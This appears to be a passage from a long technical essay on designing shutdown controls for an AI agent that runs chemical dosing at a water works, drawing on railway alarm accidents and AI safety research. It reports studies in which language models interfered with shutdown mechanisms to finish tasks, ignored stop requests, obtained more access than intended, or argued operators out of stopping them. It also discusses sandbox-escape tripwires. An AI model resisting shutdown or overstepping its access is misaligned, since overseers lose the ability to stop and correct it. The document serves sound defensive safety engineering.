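This falls to 2 when ε is 0.4, and at higher values of ε the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

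A badly designed interface therefore does damage twice. The operator makes worse decisions, and an agent that reasons this way has less to gain from consulting the operator. If *f* is the share of good actions that the operator refuses and *m* the share of bad ones that the operator lets through, deferring is worth

6 − 6*f* − 4*m*.

At the error rates Hossain and colleagues measured, it is worth about 3.3 with a conventional prompt and 4.2 with a screen that states the consequence.

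By the same formula, refusing good actions gives this agent more reason to bypass the operator than approving everything does. An operator who approves everything has *m* = 1 and *f* = 0, so deferring is worth 2, the same as acting alone. Automation bias therefore gives the agent no reason to bypass the operator, as long as waiting doesn't lower the payoff. At the water works, an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal. If the operator always decides correctly when present but is away for a share *u* of the prompts, deferring is worth 6(1 − *u*), which is less than 2 once *u* exceeds two-thirds. Refusal is still the safer default, but the plant has to staff the control room well enough that an agent doesn't gain by bypassing the operator.

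A fixed ε simplifies the original model, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. There, the person chooses wrongly with probability 1/(1 + e^(|*U*|/β)), where *U* is the value of the action and β measures how irrational the person is. With β = 5, the person is wrong 45% of the time about an action worth ±1 but only 12% of the time about one worth ±10. That seems optimistic for approval prompts, where people often miss rare but dangerous requests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

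Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot can learn about the action's value in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. They add that designers can't simply make the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from.

The game's largest assumption is that the robot aims to benefit the person. Nobody can confirm that about the language model at the water works. A team can use the game to identify which flaws in an interface would reward an agent for bypassing it, but the game isn't evidence that a particular agent will defer.

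### Learning from interruptions

Some agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. If such an agent earns a reward for finishing a task and nothing when somebody interrupts it, it may learn to keep people away from the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for agents that don't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Suppose that after a certain move, an agent's best next action would earn a reward of 10, but half the time operators force it to take an action that earns 0. An agent using a method called Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, so it values the move at 5 and comes to prefer moves after which nobody interferes. An agent using another method, Q-learning, values a move by the best action that could follow, so it still values the move at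 10 and the interruptions don't change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so.

The proof holds only under certain conditions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that an agent interrupted all the time would never learn the task, so interruptions take effect only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) adds that the method works only if a setting in the learning rule changes slowly enough. A water works could hardly accept a stop command that at first works only some of the time, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

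It also isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards higher reward, aren't safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes makes them so. Developers commonly train language-model agents with such methods. The theory also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can learn what the stop button does by reading the plant's manual, before anyone has pressed it.

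### Why a button may not be enough

The philosopher Elliott Thornley begins *The Shutdown Problem* by observing that an AI that always did what people wanted would also shut down when they wanted. Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably, so a shutdown button is the natural next idea. Thornley then proves a theorem about when an agent would not interfere with such a button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's theorem about when an agent will tamper with its shutdown button. Thornley assumes that the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He also assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the consequences of tampering, not the tampering itself. He proves that such an agent will reliably tamper with the button unless it is indifferent between what it expects after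 a press and what it expects without one.

For example, suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to continuing to run and 4 to being shut down, and there is a 0.5 chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Lowering the chance of a press to 0.1 raises that to 9.4, so the agent lowers it. If the two values were swapped, the agent would try to get the button pressed. Only an agent that valued both outcomes equally would have no reason to interfere.

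The main dispute is over the assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that carries on after the request is defying somebody. An agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to defying them. Thornley replies that training an aversion to tampering into an agent would be hard. Thorstad answers that this difficulty matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which the theorem doesn't show.

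Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation with many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad points out that real models generalise from experience, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

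These are good objections to the claim Thorstad is criticising, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. They are weaker against the worry that an agent running a water works might mostly respect people's wishes but occasionally ignore a stop order so that it can finish a job. Such an agent would not end civilisation, but it could put a dangerous amount of a chemical in a town's water.

Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes a small game in which an agent collects coins for two moves, or for five if it uses a button to delay its shutdown. An ordinary agent delays whenever that brings more coins. The trained agent delays only half the time, however many coins it gives up. Thorstad objects that the trained agent performs worse. For an operator, the problem is instead that the agent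 still uses the button half the time.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal. The AI pursues a secondary goal, its useful work, because it can't reach its off button. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape. The off button is just outside the inner sandbox, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. An AI that became dangerously capable would escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off.

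One of Conitzer's examples is a web page that shuts down the AI as soon as it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted internet access, it would go straight to that page. This tripwire gives the AI a reason to reveal abilities that it might hide from an ordinary one.

Conitzer shows informally that developers would never create a dangerous AI under four conditions:

- Every dangerous ability has an easier counterpart that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
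- Developers increase abilities gradually enough to test an AI that can escape but isn't yet dangerous.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and doesn't claim that they hold. I think the last is the least likely to hold, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer also warns that people might depend on an AI for years before it reaches the button.

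An AI that can't reach the button may try to get people to press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, discuss this objection to an earlier version of the idea and argue that it isn't so serious. It might be serious for a water works, since the AI could get an operator to press the button by proposing a frightening dose. The design would reduce missed stops but cause more false ones, possibly at bad moments. Conitzer intends it as a failsafe for an AI that proves more powerful than expected, which differs from stopping a dosing agent during routine operation.

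### What models do when told to stop

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Partway through a simple task, each model learned that a shutdown would cut the task short. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, and some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

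Interference with shutdown varied widely with the model and the wording of the instruction. Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced interference to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Many developers would put such an instruction in the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey it there than in the user's message.

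Critics attribute the result to ambiguous instructions, since the models were told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the interference in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The interference did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The critics are probably right that these experiments don't reveal a survival drive. But a model can avoid shutdown just to finish its task, and an operator dealing with an overdose at three in the morning may not have time to write unambiguous instructions.

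Newer models usually stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of software tasks and tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result for any one model was 11.7%, while two models never exceeded 0.3%.

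Without the signature check, the worst model failed to comply with 47.5% of requests on the same set of tasks, and another model's failure rate rose from 0% to 23%. In about three-quarters of all failures without the check, the agent kept working without refusing. Monitoring software that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed these cases.

Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests and 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model most likely to ignore a genuine request, obeyed none of the false ones. An agent that cannot check who sent a request tends either to obey false requests or to ignore genuine ones. This is another reason for the water works' stop button to act on the program between the agent and the pumps rather than on the agent.

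The test measures only obedience. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score by persuading its operator never to request a shutdown.

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour by placing 21 agents in simulated workplaces where nobody gave them malicious instructions. When an agent faced a shutdown or new restrictions, it took a risky action in 15.8% of cases. This figure includes actions such as deceiving somebody or leaking private data, so it doesn't measure how often agents resisted a stop. The average across all the motives tested was higher, at 20.9%, and the rate was highest, at 26.0%, when a risky shortcut would save effort. If real workplaces are similar, a team that looks only for agents trying to avoid shutdown or restrictions will miss much of the harm that agents do for more ordinary reasons.

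### Three ways to fit the AI into existing methods

A security team can treat the agent as an insider, since it has legitimate access and may misuse it. The team then applies its usual measures against insiders by restricting the agent's permissions, keeping logs the agent can't edit and requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions. This approach is practical because the team already has the tools and the authority to use them.

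Much of what restrains human insiders, such as vetting and the fear of losing their jobs or going to prison, doesn't carry over to an AI agent. A software update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight, which rarely happens with people. The two-person rule is weaker when two copies of the same model fill both roles, because they may well fail together. That would push the one-in-10,000 risk calculated for two independent operators back towards 1%. A team that looks for bad intentions may also overlook an agent that disables the stop while doing exactly what a technician asked.

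For a safety team, the agent can be a common cause of both the hazard and the failed stop. This breaks the assumption that the stop is no more likely to be broken when someone needs it. Suppose the agent has also disabled the stop in a share *s* of the demands. With yearly tests and no bypasses, the chance of failure on demand is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.0088.

To keep this below the target of 0.01, *s* must stay below about 0.0012, or one demand in 800. With a demand every two years, the town would expect one such event in about 1,600 years, so nobody can check the figure by experience. The remedy is to separate the stop from everything the agent can change, which works whether the agent would disable the stop deliberately or by accident.

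Treating *s* as a fixed number ignores the agent's ability to adapt. If engineers protect one route to the stop, an agent trying to avoid being stopped might look for another, which a corroded contact can't do. A corroded contact also fails in a test just as it does in an emergency, whereas some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

A usability team can treat the agent as a source of misleading information. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how a model might discourage a user from shutting down an AI system by objecting that the transition is risky or that the organisation would lose valuable knowledge. These objections seem practical, but they serve to keep the system running. At the water works, the agent might tell an operator that stopping it now would leave the town short of water. The team can respond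 by showing operators readings that come directly from the sensors and having engineers decide in advance when it is safe to stop the agent.

The agent's warning may be true, so operators who learn to ignore everything it says against a stop will sometimes stop it when the tanks are nearly empty. A conventional user study also tests a fixed set of screens, while an agent can adapt its argument to the operator. This approach covers only what happens before the operator decides, so it would miss an agent that has already disabled the button.

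### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing AI agents. One of the report's ten principles is that operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. The report advises developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system the agent runs on, and makes whoever controls that system responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

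This principle doesn't require the team to know why an agent might interfere. But the contributors say their practices address compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents, not the wider risk from agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. Even here, most attention goes to the two categories that security and safety engineers already knew.

The water works can apply the principle by listing everything the agent can change, including files, programs, permissions, schedules and the load on shared servers, and then listing every part of the stop path. Anything on both lists needs a redesign or a written reason for leaving it there. The operator's screen will probably be on both, because the agent writes the prompts, so at least the chlorine readings and the stop button's status light should reach the operator by another route. The lists cover only the access people meant to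 give the agent, and OpenAI's test agents obtained more than they were meant to have. So the team should also try to reach the stop path from the agent's account, and try again whenever the agent gets a new tool or model.

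## Settling conflicts between the three sets of requirements

All three teams can agree to keep the water works' stop path out of the agent's reach. They agree less about who should be able to use it and what should happen when someone does. Railways have had the same disagreements over the alarm handle that any passenger can pull.

### The passenger alarm

An emergency handle that always stopped the train would let one passenger strand hundreds of others in a tunnel, but one that only alerted the driver would do nothing if the driver had collapsed, and might work too slowly if a closing door had caught somebody's coat.

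European rules therefore make the alarm's effect depend on where the train is. Under the text published by EUR-Lex (2025), pulling the handle applies the brakes at once if the train is standing at a platform or leaving one. Elsewhere, the alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically only if the driver doesn't acknowledge it within about ten seconds. The driver can override that braking at any time.

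London Underground's alarms also stop a train that is at least partly in a station, and otherwise let it run on to the next one. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that this is because staff can best deal with an emergency in a station. Stopping anywhere else can create a new danger. *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction* describes a train that became stranded in west London in July 2019 with at least 500 people aboard. As conditions worsened, about 30 of them opened doors and climbed down onto track that was still live.

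False alarms are another reason to give the driver some control over whether an alarm stops the train. Greater Anglia, an English train company, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,000 minutes of delay, or about 18 minutes each (Holden, 2019, *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*). On those trains, the alarm applied the brakes immediately, and the driver couldn't override it and had to walk back to reset it. Under the European rules, a driver between stations could have acknowledged the alarm and carried on.

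"Malicious" may be too strong a word for some of these passengers. The company's head of safety said people had recently pulled the handle because they had slept past their stop or wanted to get off. RailStaff reports 89 activations between April and early September 2021, 13% of them by passengers who wanted help. A threat model that lists only pranksters would omit passengers who use the wrong control for an ordinary need.

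### Two trains partly in a tunnel

On 25 August 2013 a Central line train had moved about five metres out of Holland Park station when smoke led a passenger to pull an alarm. The brakes stopped the train with part of the first car in the tunnel and all the doors locked. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight.

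Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes, and the driver mistook the later ones for the first one sounding again. He made no announcement to the whole train and left the cab to investigate without his radio. The controllers could see on camera that passengers were climbing out but had no way to tell him. About 13 people, including children, escaped, mostly through the gaps between cars. The driver opened the doors almost four minutes after the train stopped.

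Something very similar happened at Clapham Common ten years later. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes a train that stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel. About 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves out, many through broken windows. Passengers heard no announcement for four and a half minutes because the driver was trying to reach the control room and thought the smoke was a routine brake dust problem.

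A station assistant on the platform could have used a valve to open the doors from outside. The rule book allowed this in an emergency, but the assistant apparently didn't know that, and radioed a manager for permission. A passenger broke the first window about half a minute later. The assistant called three more times without an answer, and opened the doors when the control room gave the order, 2 minutes and 21 seconds after first asking.

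In both cases the alarm stopped the train within seconds, so a test that counted missed stops would have shown no failures. Smoke alone doesn't explain the panic, since RAIB mentions heavier smoke at South Kensington station in November 2013, when passengers reportedly stayed calm. At Holland Park and Clapham Common, passengers smelled burning, found the doors locked and saw little or no response from staff.

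London Underground reviewed the alarm's design after Holland Park and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. It added a similar scenario to drivers' training but dropped it in 2016, before the driver at Clapham Common trained. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the rail regulator, lists two of the three recommendations from that accident as still open.

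### Who may stop the agent

The case for letting anyone stop a system is that the nearest person often notices the danger first. The case for checking identity is that some people will abuse the stop. Suppose a check prevents *F* false stops a year, each costing *C*. Suppose also that there are *D* demands a year, that the check keeps out the rightful user on a share *d* of them, and that each missed stop costs *L*. The check is worthwhile if

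*F* × *C* > *D* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose a login on the water works' stop button would prevent ten false stops a year, but would block one needed stop in fifty because somebody had forgotten a password. If a stop is needed every two years, the login adds 0.01 missed stops a year. It is then worthwhile only if a missed stop does less than 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. A false stop means a few hours of manual dosing, which does little harm compared with poisoning a town, so the button should have no login. The locked control-room door already keeps most strangers away from it. Remote withdrawal of the agent's credentials needs a login, because anyone with a network connection could otherwise try it.

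The water works can also give people different powers to stop the agent. The laboratory technician, who can currently only report a bad reading, could get a button that pauses the agent for thirty minutes and alerts the operators. An operator could stop the agent completely, and an on-call engineer could revoke its credentials on every system. A prank by the technician would then pause the agent for thirty minutes at most.

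A stop control that can only cut off all users at once can affect more people than intended. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Stop controls that differ in reach work only if people know which one they may use. The assistant at Clapham Common had the authority to act and access to the valve, but still waited. People may also use the strongest control for convenience. *Overuse of emergency/distress calls*, from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB), contains a complaint that train drivers used the emergency call to jump the radio queue. By contrast, the driver at Clapham Common never pressed the "mayday" button, which would have given his call priority.

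Logging who stopped the system can replace some of the blocking. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical equipment, says each log entry should identify the user or account behind an event. People can press a plain button without logging in, so the water works would need a camera or the shift roster to identify who pressed it. The log will deter an employee who fears dismissal, but not an outsider using a stolen account or someone who, like the Germanwings co-pilot, doesn't expect to face the consequences. It may also deter honest operators, unless managers keep their promise not to punish stops made in good faith.

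Hiding the control is a cruder way to prevent abuse. It reduces pranks, as with the escalator button, but it wouldn't have helped the railway passengers who wanted assistance. European rules require a clearly visible alarm in nearly every passenger area. They also require a separate device for contacting someone who can help if the driver is the only staff member aboard. At the water works, the stop button should be as visible as the railway alarm, with the pause button as the less drastic alternative. Instructions for withdrawing the agent's credentials can stay out of sight, since only a few trained people need them.

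### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Passengers can pull the alarm handle, but only the crew can reset it. The water works follows the same pattern by letting one operator stop the agent but requiring two to restart it. A mistaken restart brings back the original danger, which is worse than the few hours of manual work a mistaken stop causes.

Each confirmation prompt catches some errors but makes people pay less attention to the next one. The team should therefore require operators to confirm restarts and large changes, but never a stop.

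Repeated alarms need similar care. At Holland Park, five more alarms interrupted the driver as he talked to passengers and the controller, and he had to acknowledge each one. European rules let a driver's first acknowledgement cover all later alarms until the crew has reset them. That reduces the driver's work, but seven alarms are much better evidence of a serious problem than one. If the water works groups its alarms, the screen should still show how many there are and where they came from.

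Lawmakers have paid little attention to restarting stopped AI systems. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping, and that none fully explains when operation may resume. After a method of bypassing its models' safeguards prompted the government's order, Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages. The water works could likewise let the agent first read sensors, then propose changes, and finally make small ones. The water works should write down the conditions for each stage in advance, because a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to relax them.

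An attacker can exploit a stop that is easy to trigger and hard to undo, as happened with forged radio signals on Polish railways. The rule also works badly when the stopped state is dangerous. In November 2017 a faulty component braked a train just short of Peckham Rye station in London with about 450 passengers aboard, and the driver couldn't release the brakes, according to RAIB's *Peckham Rye* (2018).

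The water works' fixed chlorine ratio is safe for only a limited number of hours. If restarting the agent takes longer than that and nobody can dose by hand, a strict restart procedure endangers the town. The team should time both the restart and the switch to manual dosing. If neither is fast enough, a single operator should be able to restart the agent, with the agent limited to a narrow range of doses.

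### Locks and bypasses

Security specialists usually want a lock to stay shut when it fails, while safety engineers often want it to open. European train doors partly satisfy both groups. They stay locked if their controls lose power, but each has an emergency device that passengers can use to open it below 10 km/h. A device that also works at higher speeds must require at least two separate actions.

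London Underground trains have no such device, because passengers could step into the gap between the train and the tunnel wall and touch a live rail. At Clapham Common, the lack of one protected passengers in the front two cars but trapped those in the other four. An Australian inquiry, in a recommendation listed by BNHCRC, proposed a delay between a passenger's attempt to open a door and the door's release. The guard could use that time to speak to the passenger and block the release if there was no emergency. That would work well against pranks, but a guard who misheard "fire" as "fight" might keep the door shut.

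At the water works, the important lock is the program between the agent and the pumps. If that program fails, the agent should lose access to the pumps while operators keep manual control through separate wiring. The control-room door should stay locked from the outside in a power cut, so that nobody can get in by cutting the power, but staff need a mechanical key and a way out that always works.

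Some disagreement about locks is over words. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on applying the safety standard IEC 61508 together with the industrial security series IEC 62443. About five of its pages explain terms with different definitions. A team should therefore write "the agent can't send commands" instead of "the gate fails safe", which a security specialist and a safety engineer might understand differently.

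A bypass deliberately opens a lock, and a time limit keeps the lock from staying open if someone forgets to close it, as truck drivers forget to turn the brake assistant back on. With a four-hour limit, the eleven hours a year that level 2 allows at the water works would cover two full-length bypasses but not three.

When the four-hour bypass expires, the agent should lose its access to the pumps. Marking the stop as active again would be dangerous if a technician still had it disassembled. European trains treat a disabled passenger alarm with similar caution. The cab display shows the fault permanently, and pulling the handle brakes the train directly. Technicians can still defeat the time limit by renewing the bypass every four hours, so somebody has to count the renewals. The bypass could also expire during a storm, when the operators most want the agent's help.

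### How fast, and from where

An instant halt leaves an attacker or a faulty agent no time to interfere, but it can do harm that an ordered shutdown avoids. Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) weighs the two for an emergency that affects many trains. Automatically braking all of them, when perhaps only a few are near the danger, would take control away from their drivers and might damage heavy freight trains. Lowering their speed limit instead lets drivers avoid stopping in unsuitable places.

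NIST likewise warns that isolating an industrial system during an attack may affect safety, and recommends a focused risk assessment before choosing a response. An operator facing a tenfold dose has no time for an assessment, so the water works has to do it in advance. NIST also recommends a written plan with steps for each type of incident, and at least enough backup power for a safe shutdown.

The water works' stop largely avoids the choice, because it cuts off the agent at once and leaves a simple program to bring the pumps to the fixed ratio. This fails if the program is faulty or an intruder has altered it. The operators then need to be able to shut off the dosing by hand, even if that means stopping it abruptly.

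A local button works without a network, and the person pressing it can often see the plant, while remote withdrawal works when the control room is empty or the threat is in it. The two London evacuations show the danger of having the people who can see the problem and the people who can act in different places. At Holland Park, the controllers saw passengers escaping but couldn't open the doors. At Clapham Common, the assistant could see the passengers escaping and open the doors, but waited for somebody who could do neither.

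The water works should have both remote and on-site controls, but they needn't have the same powers. CEN's *Railway applications* (2022), the European standard for mainline passenger alarms, forbids disabling the equipment in a passenger area automatically or remotely, so a member of staff has to do it in person. By the same logic, remote staff could stop the water works' agent, but only a person at the plant could disable its stop button. An intruder on the network could then cause a false stop but couldn't quietly disable the button.

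At least one override path should contain nothing the agent can alter. The outside valve on a London train is a good model, because staff can use it without the driver or the driver's controls. At the water works, the button could operate a relay that physically disconnects the agent's link to the plant. The relay would still need testing, because it can corrode and a person can sabotage it.

### Acknowledging the press

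The CEN standard requires a signal at the handle within one second and an alert in the driver's cab within two. When the driver acknowledges the alarm, the flashing light at the handle becomes steady. Passengers then know that somebody has noticed and are less likely to act on their own.

However, the acknowledgement has to make clear what will happen next and reach everyone affected, so an indicator light isn't enough. The trains at Holland Park and Clapham Common already had a "driver aware" sign at the handle, but it didn't show passengers beside it what the driver would do, and those elsewhere in the train might not have seen it.

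The water works could use two lights. One would come on when the program starts blocking the agent's commands, and the other when flow meters confirm that the pumps have reached the fixed ratio. If only the first comes on, the operator knows to go to the pumps. An automatic message would alert staff elsewhere, so that they don't restart the agent or send it new work.

The rule that every signal gets a visible acknowledgement fails when an intruder is standing beside the operator, because a bright light would show the intruder that the operator had asked for help. The operator therefore also needs a silent way to alert remote staff, who can withdraw the agent's credentials. This alert should be the only signal without a visible acknowledgement.

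### Always and never

These conflicts are especially severe for nuclear weapons. The United States wants its weapons always to work when the president orders their use, and never to detonate otherwise. Weapons designers call this the always/never problem. A coded lock helps with "never", because a thief or a rogue officer doesn't have the code. It makes "always" harder, because an attack could kill the people who hold the codes or cut their communications. A lock that fails could either allow an unauthorized detonation or block an authorized one, and both could be catastrophic.

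Designers found a partial solution for accidents, though it does not protect against a person who has the codes. A "strong link" is a switch that isolates the detonators until it receives a signal that a fire or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link gives way. A burning weapon therefore fails towards "never", which is sensible because hardly anyone would want to use it.

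The water works' stop is much easier to design because a false stop there does much less harm than a missed one. That wouldn't be true of an AI that controlled the ventilators in an intensive-care ward. If a false stop on the ward did as much harm as a missed one, making the stop easy to use could kill patients, so the login that wasn't worthwhile at the water works would be well worth having.

A backup that keeps the ventilators running at a safe setting would make a false stop much less dangerous, so the stop could again be easy to use. Such a backup will often be more worthwhile than another lock. If the hospital can't build the backup, its designers face an always/never problem, which they should settle before they connect the AI to the ventilators.

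## Combining the analyses and testing the result

Suppose a technician disconnects the water works' stop button for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it. That night, junk traffic overloads the login server that remote staff need to withdraw the agent's credentials. The safety team had listed the disconnected button and the security team the junk traffic, but each assumed the other way of stopping the agent would still work. Engineers have several methods for finding such combinations of failures.

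### Starting from the loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead of its causes. The team first names the losses it can't accept, such as poisoned customers, and then the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, such as too much chlorine in the outgoing water. Next it draws the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. At the water works, the operators supervise the agent, the agent commands the pumps, and sensor readings travel back up the chain.

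The team then asks how each order in the drawing could be unsafe. STPA lists four possible ways, which the table applies to the order to stop the agent.

| How the order can be unsafe | At the water works |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The operator lets an overdose continue |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The operator stops the agent when nobody on shift can dose by hand |
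| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Staff cut off the agent before the pumps have reached the fixed ratio |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Two operators restart the agent before anyone has repaired the faulty sensor |

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each entry. STPA-Sec, the security version, has the same steps but covers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. A stop might come too late because the alarm was stuck behind forty trivial ones, because an intruder sent those forty, or because the agent ranked the alarm as minor. A separate alarm wired directly to the chlorine sensor would help in all three cases. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that a physical process responds only to its own physical and chemical state, whatever started the disturbance. The team can therefore fix some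 problems without agreeing on who or what would cause them.

An arrow labelled "stop" in an abstract control structure may not show that the command relies on a shared server. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), a later variant called STPA-SafeSec maps the control structure to real components. At that step, the water works would notice if the button and the remote withdrawal both depended on one login server.

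### STPA on AI agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe order they found was a kill command that arrives after the agent has done the damage. This can happen if staff recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or if the warning sits in a queue. Nothing is broken in either case, so a search for faulty parts would probably miss both.

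They also used two related methods, which turned up different problems. The first is to examine a published safety policy as if it were an early design document. This showed that companies' policies name somebody who can expand an AI's use before an audit, but nobody who can likewise restrict it. Such a person may exist without being named in a public document. The second, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is to work out how ordinary variations in people's work could add up to an accident. Several changes, each reasonable on its own, together weaken every safeguard at once: exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to check in the same time.

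A water works under pressure to save money could likewise allow longer bypasses, widen the range of automatic doses and run fewer drills. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts to evade its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

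*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) turns STPA into a set of prompts for finding AI-specific causes of loss of control. It covers a simple control loop, but not yet systems with several agents or AIs that modify their own training.

A program can enforce rules derived from an STPA study. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves a user's calendar clashes. The agent moves a work meeting and, without any attacker involved, tells colleagues about the medical appointment that caused the clash. The paper proposes a separate program that always blocks some of the agent's actions, always requires others, allows others freely, and refers the rest to the user. The water works' rules fit the same scheme: they block the agent's commands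 after a stop, require an alert to remote staff, allow small dose changes, and refer large ones to an operator.

Doshi and colleagues then described the calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. For sequences up to that length, this is stronger evidence than any number of trials, which could miss some. But the check covers only the model, and the program that runs at the plant could still contain a bug.

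Language models can also help with the analysis, as when Carlucci and colleagues used them to generate candidate scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for analysis, and the hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The water works should be especially wary of having its own agent help write the threat model for stopping that agent.

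### Adding security to a hazard study

A plant that already has a HAZOP study can reuse it for a security review. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a review that goes through the study one scenario at a time. The analyst asks whether an attacker who controlled the plant's computers could cause the scenario, and then whether the attacker could also defeat every safeguard against it. If the attacker couldn't defeat at least one safeguard, the analyst moves to the next scenario. If the attacker could defeat them all, the severity of the consequences determines which of four security levels the equipment must meet. These levels are sets of design requirements, unlike safety integrity levels, which are ranges of probability.

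Marszal's example is a chemical reactor that needs a flow of cool hydrogen to keep its reaction from running away. An attacker could close the hydrogen valve, hide the alarms from the operators and freeze the automatic shutdown. If the worst result is a fire that kills one person, the equipment needs security level 2, which an ordinary plant can manage. A toxic cloud that kills several people off site would require level 4, which most plants could reach only through difficult and expensive changes. Marszal recommends duplicating the shutdown in analogue circuitry instead. A second temperature sensor trips a relay that closes the valve feeding the reaction. This circuit has no software to hack, so the scenario no longer requires any security level.

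At the water works, an intruder who controlled the computers could order a tenfold dose, fake the operator's approval and switch off a software dose limiter, but couldn't make a dosing pump deliver more than its mechanism allows. In this review, a smaller pump would therefore be preferable to better passwords, provided it can still deliver the highest dose the town ever needs.

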